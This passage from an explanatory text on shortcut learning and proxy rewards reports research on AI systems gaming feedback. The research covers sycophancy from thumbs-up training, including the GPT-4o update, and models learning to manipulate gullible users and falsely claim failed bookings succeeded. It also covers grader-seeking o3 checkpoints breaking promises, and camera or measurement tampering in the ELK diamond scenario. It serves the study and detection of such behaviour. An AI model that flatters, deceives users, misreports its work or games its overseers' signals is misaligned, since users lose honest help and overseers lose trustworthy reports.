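Flattery raises approval by 16 points, twice the gain from better accuracy, and is much easier to learn. It also makes a thumbs-up a less reliable sign of a correct answer. Of the answers that get a thumbs-up, 82% are correct for the original chatbot and 75% for the flattering one. A company that checked the signal before training would therefore overestimate how reliable it will be afterwards.

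Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring replies to the quirks of the people who judge them, so that the replies look better without being better.

Companies usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward, the best model under the usual objective is

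$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose 5% of the original replies are flattering, and the reward is the expected share of thumbs-up, 0.84 for flattering replies and 0.68 for the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about five, and 21% of replies become flattering. At $\beta = 0.05$, 56% do.

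*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators compare replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training increases or decreases agreement with the user depends on how agreement and the learned reward vary together in the original model's replies. To a first approximation, agreement increases if the agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the others.

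### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

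A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while user feedback gives them 0.68 and 0.84. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.69. The ranking reverses at about 38%, even though each signal's scores stay the same.

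Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

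The A/B test was weak evidence because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which the training had optimised. A sycophantic model should do well on those rates. Testing AVE-Net only on pairs built by the program that built its training pairs would have missed its timing flaw in the same way.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

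In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first.

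These accounts contain no measurements of sycophancy, and the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's explanation, which it described as an early assessment, is plausible but doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can be sycophantic before anyone trains it on people's preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the usual account that sycophancy increases significantly during RLHF because the reward model has learned to favour agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this account on three open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's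 stated opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

After supervised training on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after the preference training that followed. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases came from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which raised the rate at which OLMo 3 agreed with the user's opinion from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5%.

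So removing human preferences from training would probably not remove sycophancy, because much of it appears to come from the text and example conversations that models learn from earlier. But OpenAI's explanation could still be right. The previous version of GPT-4o had also learned from text and examples, yet the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues studied standard preference training, not the addition of a reward based on ChatGPT users' reactions.

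### Harmful advice for the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user reactions could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that initially behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In most situations, another copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

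| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Deciding whether to do something harmful | A good experience in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
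| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, despite the model's safety training against it. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated replies sensibly and had background descriptions that presented them as independent. A minority rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the two groups' descriptions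 differed in something other than gullibility.

An average approval score would barely reveal that a model gives harmful advice to a small minority of users. Suppose 98% of users give good advice a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the other 2% give a thumbs-up to good advice 20% of the time and to harmful advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns 78.8% approval. Giving the minority harmful advice instead raises this to 80%, a gain of only 1.2 points. Training can still produce this behavior, because harmful advice raises approval by 60 points in conversations with the minority.

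Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even in models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no differently from the original. These tests use general questions, which may lack the background details about a user that trigger the harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Harmful behaviour decreased only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but the model did better on the standard tests, so the remedy could make it look safer than it was. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out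 of booking, which the filtering model was worse at recognising.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, or how often a chatbot could recognise them. They show that a model can learn to identify such users if they exist and something in the conversation distinguishes them. Most companies would also reward helpfulness and safety during training, which might lower the total reward for harmful replies.

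### Love reactions and goodbyes

User feedback also contains information that annotators may not be able to provide, because annotators follow a company's guidelines and their priorities can differ from those of the chatbot's users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1% of replies receive. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, with 8% higher odds for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share. This is a correlation, so the replies that received hearts may not be why people stayed.

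Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would react with a heart, called a Love reaction. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes in Love reactions. This correlation is very high, but Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the prediction will remain a good measure of quality once a model learns to increase it.

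They then used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful but asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. The goodbye was mostly a sign that the conversation had gone well, as a brake light is a sign that the driver has braked. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason or said goodbye several times in a row. Per 100,000 replies,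 it earned about 28 more hearts than the original model and said "bye" in about 2,080 more replies.

Combining signals helped limit the damage. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes and a much smaller loss of helpfulness. They suggest counting the Love reward only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which might work better than adding the rewards together.

Meta relied less on users' reactions in another project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question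 how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

In seven-day tests, seven of the eight models released to the public increased both measures of engagement, with one measure rising by up to 19.4%. But engagement was the project's goal, so these tests don't show whether people benefited from using the characters more. Combining user feedback with other signals is only partly reassuring, since OpenAI did so in the GPT-4o update. The weight given to each signal matters, and so does having a test that doesn't depend on users' approval.

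### A diamond seen through a camera

Sensor readings can have the same weakness when they stand in for an outcome that people can't check directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan the system considers, a model predicts what a camera will show afterwards. People judge these predicted videos, another model learns to copy their judgements, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating.

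People can understand simple plans, but they have to rely on the video to judge very complicated ones. Some of those plans may leave the camera showing the diamond in place after it is gone, and they get the same rating as plans that protect it. The grasping robot could hardly change its force reading without holding something, but no similar constraint links the camera image to whether the diamond is there.

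More sensors would help, but searching for plans that satisfy them weakens their protection. Suppose three independent sensors each wrongly show the diamond as safe after 1% of failed plans. All three are wrong together after one failed plan in a million. But if only one plan in 100 million protects the diamond, about 100 failed plans satisfy all three sensors for each plan that works. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than a capable system can get around.

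Researchers would rather use what the prediction model has already computed. To predict correctly that a camera will still show a diamond that is gone, the model must somehow represent that the camera is no longer reliable. Researchers could therefore add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They could train it on simple situations in which people know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

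Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. One is a direct translator, which reports what the model has inferred about the vault, and the other is a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
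| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| It is gone and the camera is misleading | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The training data can contain only cases that people judge correctly, as in the first two rows, and the reporters agree on those cases. If people mislabel some cases, training even favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. CCS had a similar problem, since a probe could track what someone believes instead of what is true.

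Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical camera images, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could respond to some other difference between the situations, such as whether a door is open.

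Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can find one plausible case of failure. Their thought experiment therefore shows that the human simulator is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

### Detecting misleading measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the problem into a test with known answers. It presents four text datasets in which each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. The measurements are always right in the simple "trusted" examples but can be wrong in the more varied "untrusted" ones.

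When all the measurements indicate that the outcome occurred, an example is a real positive if it did occur and a fake positive if it didn't. Detectors can learn from every measurement, but not from the true outcomes of the untrusted examples. Their AUC measures how well they separate real positives from fake ones.

The diamond dataset contains short computer programs, and the question is whether a simulated diamond is still in its vault after the program has run. Each variant has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained small probes on its activations. The two best worked as follows:

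- **Inconsistency.** One probe learned to recognise examples whose measurements contradict each other. A contradiction suggests that something has interfered with some of the measurements, and successful interference may leave similar traces in the activations.
- **Unusualness.** The other learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones. Fake positives may look less like the trusted examples than real positives do.

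The two probes had AUCs of 93% and 91%. Without using the true outcomes, the researchers also tried to set a threshold that would miss 5% of the fake positives. The actual miss rates were 3.8% with the first probe and 3.5% with the second.

Detection worked less well on the other three datasets. The inconsistency probe beat simple methods on stories about an AI system with a profit target and on texts edited according to a list of conditions, but it did much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes. In the fourth dataset, the task is to determine whether a program is correct, with test results as the measurements. This task is the closest of the four to a problem developers already face, but no method beat the simple ones on it. The language model was poor at predicting the test results, so the probes had less information to use.

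The good results on the diamond dataset may also depend partly on its examples, which a program assembled from templates. When Roger and colleagues replaced keywords, symbols and common words in the code with arbitrary letters, the results hardly changed, which suggests that the models mostly used patterns in the examples rather than their knowledge of programming. The datasets were also fixed, so no system was learning to avoid detection. If developers rewarded a model for passing the detector, the detector's score would become another signal that the model could influence.

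### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's output. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes.

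The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only preferences, so the models had no examples of the behaviour to imitate. The documents had to state both preferences because a model told only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

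Højmark and colleagues then measured how often each copy used a given style $f$. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the shift towards the grader's preference is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \text{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the rate of style $f$ when the grader is said to want it and the other party is said not to. A positive value means that the model sided with the grader.

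They applied this to four stages of one OpenAI o3 training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties instead, the results changed comparatively little between stages, so the later stages had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

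In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The documents said that the grader rewarded either task completion or honesty, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
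|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late model look like an improvement. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

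To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tried to identify that party from the models' behaviour. This usually worked, but in three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The method also gave the expected result for two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training by another group. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

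The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed in two of the four main coding tests. The run left out safety training, so the results don't show how the released version of o3 behaves.

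## What the cases share, how they differ, and how shortcuts are caught

The table compares the eight cases and gives one shortcut from each. The fourth column shows whether the shortcut came from the world, the recording device, how the dataset was built, or the model's influence on the signal.

| Signal | Goal | Shortcut | Where it came from | How people found it | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
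| Sound recorded with a video | Recognise what is in the scene | Exact start time of the audio clip | Dataset's construction | The embeddings did worse in searches | The same start times for matching and non-matching pairs |
| Position of a patch in a photograph | Recognise objects | Colour fringes | Recording device | Searches returned patches from the same position | Removing or blurring colour, in part |
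| Web captions | Recognise objects | Words visible in the picture | The world, strengthened by the dataset's filter | Misleading words changed the answer | Leaving out images with text, in part |
| Radiologists' reports | Detect disease | The hospital | Dataset's construction | Results fell at another hospital | Equal disease rates at each hospital |
| "Real" and "fake" labels | Detect deepfakes | Silence at the start | Dataset's construction | The silence alone separated real from fake | Random clip starts, or training on real videos only |
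| A driver's actions | Drive safely | The driver's previous action | The world | The policy did worse in control than on recordings | Trials in control or an expert's advice, on simple tasks |
| Agreement among a model's answers | Correct answers | One answer to every question | The model's own influence | Accuracy collapsed on problems with known answers | Stopping early, or collecting the votes beforehand |
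| Users' thumbs-up | Good replies | Flattery | The model's own influence | Monitoring after release | Restoring the previous version |

In all eight cases, the shortcut improved the proxy score, so that score could not reveal the shortcut. Unlike the models in the other cases, the deepfake detectors learned from labels instead of a natural signal.

The origin of a shortcut affects how hard it is to fix. If the shortcut comes from how someone built the dataset, a small change to a program may be enough, as with the start times of the audio clips. A link that exists in the world is harder to remove. For example, separating collapsed lungs from chest drains requires finding X-rays of untreated patients. When the model influences the signal, a check made before training can become outdated during training.

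### Why models use a worse cue

A model may use the grass in a picture to identify a cow, even when the cow itself is the most reliable cue. Training makes many small changes to the network, each of which lowers the loss a little, rather than comparing all the possible cues and choosing the best. Cues that are easy to extract lower the loss first, which leaves less to gain from learning harder ones.

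Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which of two cues a network relies on, using strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string contained an easy cue to the right answer, which a single layer of a network can read. The second half contained a hard cue, which no single digit hints at, so a network has to combine several digits to read it. When the easy cue was right 80% of the time and the hard cue 90%, the network still relied more on the easy one.

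This was a small network with only 256 training examples, but Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in standard image networks trained on images of shapes with different colours and textures. When colour and shape both gave the right answer every time, the networks mainly learned colour. When shape and texture both did, they mainly learned shape. The neglected cue was sometimes harder to read from the network after training than before. The order of preference matched how well a simple classifier could read each property from the untrained network, and Hermann and Lampinen suggest using this test to predict, with little compute, what a model will use.

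Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a shortcut $z_s$ and a more reliable core cue $z_c$, and mixed them into an input of 100 numbers:

$$x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and $a_s$ and $a_c$ set how strongly each cue appears. Raising $a_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable. The best possible classifier would also use the shortcut somewhat in such data, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

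With a strong enough shortcut, networks preferred it to the more reliable cue. The bias grew with the number of layers, whereas purely linear models had hardly any. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of the common ReLU type, they also derived which of the two cues has more influence. To a good approximation, it is the one with the larger product $a\mu$, where $\mu$ follows from the cue's predictivity $\rho$:

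$$\rho = \Phi(\mu)$$

and $\Phi$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable lies below the given value. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a $\mu$ of 0.84. The less reliable cue therefore has more influence once it is about 1.28/0.84, or 1.5, times as strong. The result gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, and it relies on several simplifications.

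In images, larger features can be more available to a model. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class, and a standard network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less reliable. They also pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water. As the background became a better predictor of the type of bird, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour all raised that accuracy. CLIP's difficulty with animals in unusual places may have a similar cause, since the background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does.

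### Suppression in contrastive training

Contrastive training can make a network fail even more severely to learn a useful cue. Chen placed two handwritten digits on a canvas and kept one at 20 by 20 pixels while enlarging the other. The network learned by matching altered copies of the same image. Afterwards, a simple classifier trained on its features had to recognise the small digit on its own.

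| Size of the other digit | Contrastive training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| 40 × 40 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 × 50 | 87.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 × 60 | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 × 80 | 20.3% | 99.0% |

An untrained network reaches about 17% accuracy, so at the largest size the contrastive network had learned almost nothing about the small digit. A lower temperature in the loss helped, but accuracy still fell to 39.9%. The same method worked well with eight digits of equal size, so crowding was not the cause.

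In another test, Chen drew a digit over each ImageNet photograph. The digit did not help predict the photograph's class, so it made little difference to a network trained on labels. But it appeared in both copies of the photograph that the contrastive network had to match, so it helped with the matching. As the number of distinct digits increased, the contrastive network became worse at recognising the objects.

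A larger batch is a poor defence. In the recording-device example, a cue with 16 values cut 256 candidates to about 17. Each additional bit in the cue halves the remaining candidates, so the batch has to double to leave the model as much to learn. With 20 more bits, the batch would have to be a million times as large, and Chen points out that the required batch can soon exceed the whole dataset.

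Training the network to reconstruct its input works better. Extra bits that ruined contrastive training did much less harm when the model had to reproduce the image, because the bits alone were not enough to do that. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that adding a reconstruction task to contrastive training can reduce suppression but takes too much computation at the scale of CLIP. Another option is to change the pairs, since *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* found that the choice of positive and negative pairs controls which features a network learns. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this approach when they gave CLIP captions with the words rearranged, and Smeu and colleagues used it when they took the wrong frames from the same video as the right one.

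### Predicting the target from trivial features

The quickest test for a shortcut is to check how well a trivial feature, such as the hospital's name, the length of a silence or the size of a file, predicts the target. If it predicts well, a model may be able to do well by using it. Researchers can run this test before training a large model.

It covers only features that someone has thought of and can measure. A high score also shows only that a model could use the cue. For example, two deepfake detectors trained on the same videos depended on the opening silence to very different degrees.

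Researchers could instead measure how quickly a network learns each cue, but this can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tried such a measure on a dataset of land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds. Most of the birds were land birds, and this imbalance became a second shortcut. The measure also rises with the strength of the correlation, so it doesn't cleanly separate how easy a cue is to learn from how reliable it is.

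### Withholding one modality

If a model can answer questions about an X-ray without the X-ray, it is using some other source of information. Withholding the image would also have exposed AVE-Net's timing flaw, because the model could predict the answer from the sound alone.

The test misses a shortcut that relies on a cue split between the modalities, such as a scratch in the picture that goes with a hum in the soundtrack. A model using this cue needs both parts to tell whether the picture and soundtrack belong together, so its accuracy drops to guessing when either is missing, just as it would for a model that recognised cows.

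Even a large drop in performance when an input is withheld doesn't show that a model uses that input properly. Robot policies failed almost completely when given black images, yet many had used the images mainly to recognise a familiar scene.

### Changing the suspected cue

Changing only the cue gives more direct evidence. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) did this by adding symbols to chest X-rays, one for each of five findings. During training, 81% of the images had the correct symbols, 9% had the wrong ones and 10% had none. For each finding, one test then put its symbol on every image that showed the finding, and another put it on every image that did not. A model that relied only on the symbol would always be right in the first test and wrong in the second, while a model that ignored it would do equally well in both.

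The result can still mislead when several cues point to the same answer. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs with eight added cues, such as a coloured border or a tint. Changing one cue rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how much the network's confidence changed, even when its answer stayed the same, revealed all eight.

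The change must also leave the right answer intact, which is harder to guarantee when software makes the change. If a program meant to replace the background also alters the bird, a network trained on the edited image learns from a wrong label. In an experiment by Alavi that neutralised one of two shortcuts, accuracy on the worst-affected images fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had this kind of fault.

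### Testing in new conditions

Testing a model under new conditions can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, which the previous tests seldom do. But the cue may also be present in the new conditions. A detector that relies on chest drains can do well in many hospitals, and file size helped identify fakes in two separate deepfake datasets.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looked for classes that a network could recognise from only a narrow set of visual frequencies, meaning patterns of a particular fineness. These classes included oxen and container ships. The test in new conditions replaced those two with similar classes, Holstein cattle and fishing vessels. The network recognised the replacements about as well as the average class, or better, because the same patterns were still present. A network can therefore do well in new conditions by using a shortcut.

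A poor result can also be hard to interpret, because the new images may be blurrier or their labels may follow a different definition of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out a difference in labeling before they could attribute the failure of COVID-19 detectors to shortcuts.

### Checking a random sample by hand

People can also check cases one by one to see whether the proxy agrees with the goal, for example whether a soundtrack really belongs to what the camera shows. If the two disagree in a share $d$ of cases, the chance of finding at least one disagreement in $n$ random checks is

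$$P = 1 - (1 - d)^n$$

With $d$ at 2%, the chance of finding at least one disagreement in 150 checks is $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. With 50 checks it is 64%. If $d$ is only 0.1%, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks.

The formula holds only if the checker recognises every disagreement. If the checker notices only half of them, the effective rate is 1%, and the chance of finding at least one in 150 checks falls from 95% to 78%. This matters for thumbs-up ratings because a checker may like a flattering reply for the same reason the user did.

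It also assumes that the sample comes from the conditions in which people will use the model. If the proxy and the goal disagree only in conditions outside the sample, $d$ is zero within the sample, and checking more cases from it won't reveal a disagreement. For example, the dashboard light matches the driver's braking in nearly every recorded image, and the dangerous cases arise only once the policy is driving.

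A problem may be common in a small group and absent elsewhere. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users receive harmful advice in half of their conversations, and nobody else does. The overall rate is 1%, so checking 150 random conversations has a 78% chance of finding a case. Checking ten from the group would have a 99.9% chance, but requires knowing which group to check.

Hand checks work best for a narrow question. In Alavi's experiment with bird photographs, one type of edit replaced the bird with another kind but kept the label. All 50 of these edits checked in an audit were faulty, so the method discarded that type. Without the audit, accuracy on the worst-affected images fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. For the types the method kept, the audit found 50 good edits and no bad ones, which puts the faulty share below 5.8% at 95% confidence.

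### Matched sampling

Matched sampling chooses the data so that the cue is equally common with every answer, for example by equalizing pneumonia rates across two hospitals or starting clips at random points. This removes the reason to learn the cue without hiding it, but someone has to know which cue to match.

Balancing the data can also waste most of it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an extra object, such as a stop sign or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images, so a method that keeps equally many images of every combination must discard about 99% of them. This nearly removed the effect of the extra object and greatly reduced that of the background, but accuracy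 on ordinary images fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

### Augmentation and removing a cue

Augmentation makes a cue unreliable by changing it at random, and contrastive methods depend heavily on augmentation. Chen explains that without random colour changes, the overall colours of a photograph suppress the learning of objects. But the extra bits in those experiments did harm because the augmentations didn't change them, and the same would happen with a real cue that nobody had anticipated. The wrong augmentation can also make a shortcut worse. On UrbanCars, CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, increased the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 15.3 to 45.0 points.

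Removing a known cue, for example by trimming a silence, is simple if the cue is easy to isolate. But removal often leaves part of the cue behind, and it may also discard useful information. For example, networks that never see two colours together lose information that would help them tell birds apart.

A more general idea is to penalise whatever an encoder records that the other modality doesn't confirm. The survey of multimodal learning by Wen and colleagues describes a method that adds such a penalty to CLIP's matching loss:

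$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{image}} + R_{\text{text}}), \qquad R_{\text{image}} = I(Z_{\text{image}};\ X_{\text{image}} \mid X_{\text{text}})$$

Here $L_{\text{match}}$ is the matching loss, $X$ is the image or its text, $Z$ is the embedding, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R_{\text{image}}$ measures what the image's embedding reveals about the image beyond what the text gives, and $R_{\text{text}}$ is the same measure with image and text swapped. The penalty discourages the encoder from recording the lighting, which the caption doesn't mention, but it doesn't discourage a shortcut that appears in both the image and the caption. An encoder that recorded only the number Bleeker and colleagues had planted in both would incur no penalty.

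### More varied data

More varied data weakens accidental links even if nobody has identified them. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained one network on equally many images of each of 100 classes and another on a set in which some classes were rare. The two networks relied on similar areas of the image for common classes, but the areas differed much more for rare ones. In another example, a network trained on few pictures of speedboats relied on the sea. Wan and colleagues explain that a handful of pictures often share a setting, which makes the setting look like a reliable cue. The comparison treats the network trained on balanced data as the standard, although that network may use shortcuts too.

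More data doesn't help if the link holds throughout the source. Many of ImageNet's pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently because they come from the websites of carton factories. When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on all of ImageNet's test images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it classified many more of the images as cartons. CLIP was much less sensitive, but the watermark still made it 12 to 16 points better at recognising real cartons. LAION has billions of images and contains the same watermarked cartons.

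### When removing one shortcut makes another worse

Most benchmarks contain a single known shortcut, so they can't show what happens to other shortcuts. Li and colleagues designed UrbanCars with two shortcuts, the background and an extra object, to address this. The table shows how many points of accuracy a network lost when either or both were misleading. Group DRO gives more weight in training to the groups of images on which the network does worst, and it needs labels for the shortcut.

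| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. The researchers compare this to Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. They found the same pattern with ImageNet's natural shortcuts, but the evidence is weaker. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points, which is a difference of only three images because ImageNet has 50 test images per class.

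Alavi offers an explanation in which the network doesn't rely on the second shortcut any more than before. In a simplified linear model, every cue has a fixed weight. The network is right when the weight of the true cue, plus the weights of the shortcuts that happen to agree with it, exceeds the weights of the misleading ones:

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

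Suppose the car has a weight of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. When only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the network is right. If training removes the influence of the background, the total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network is wrong because the background no longer offsets the object's unchanged weight. When both are misleading, the same training raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5, which improves the worst case but still leaves the network wrong.

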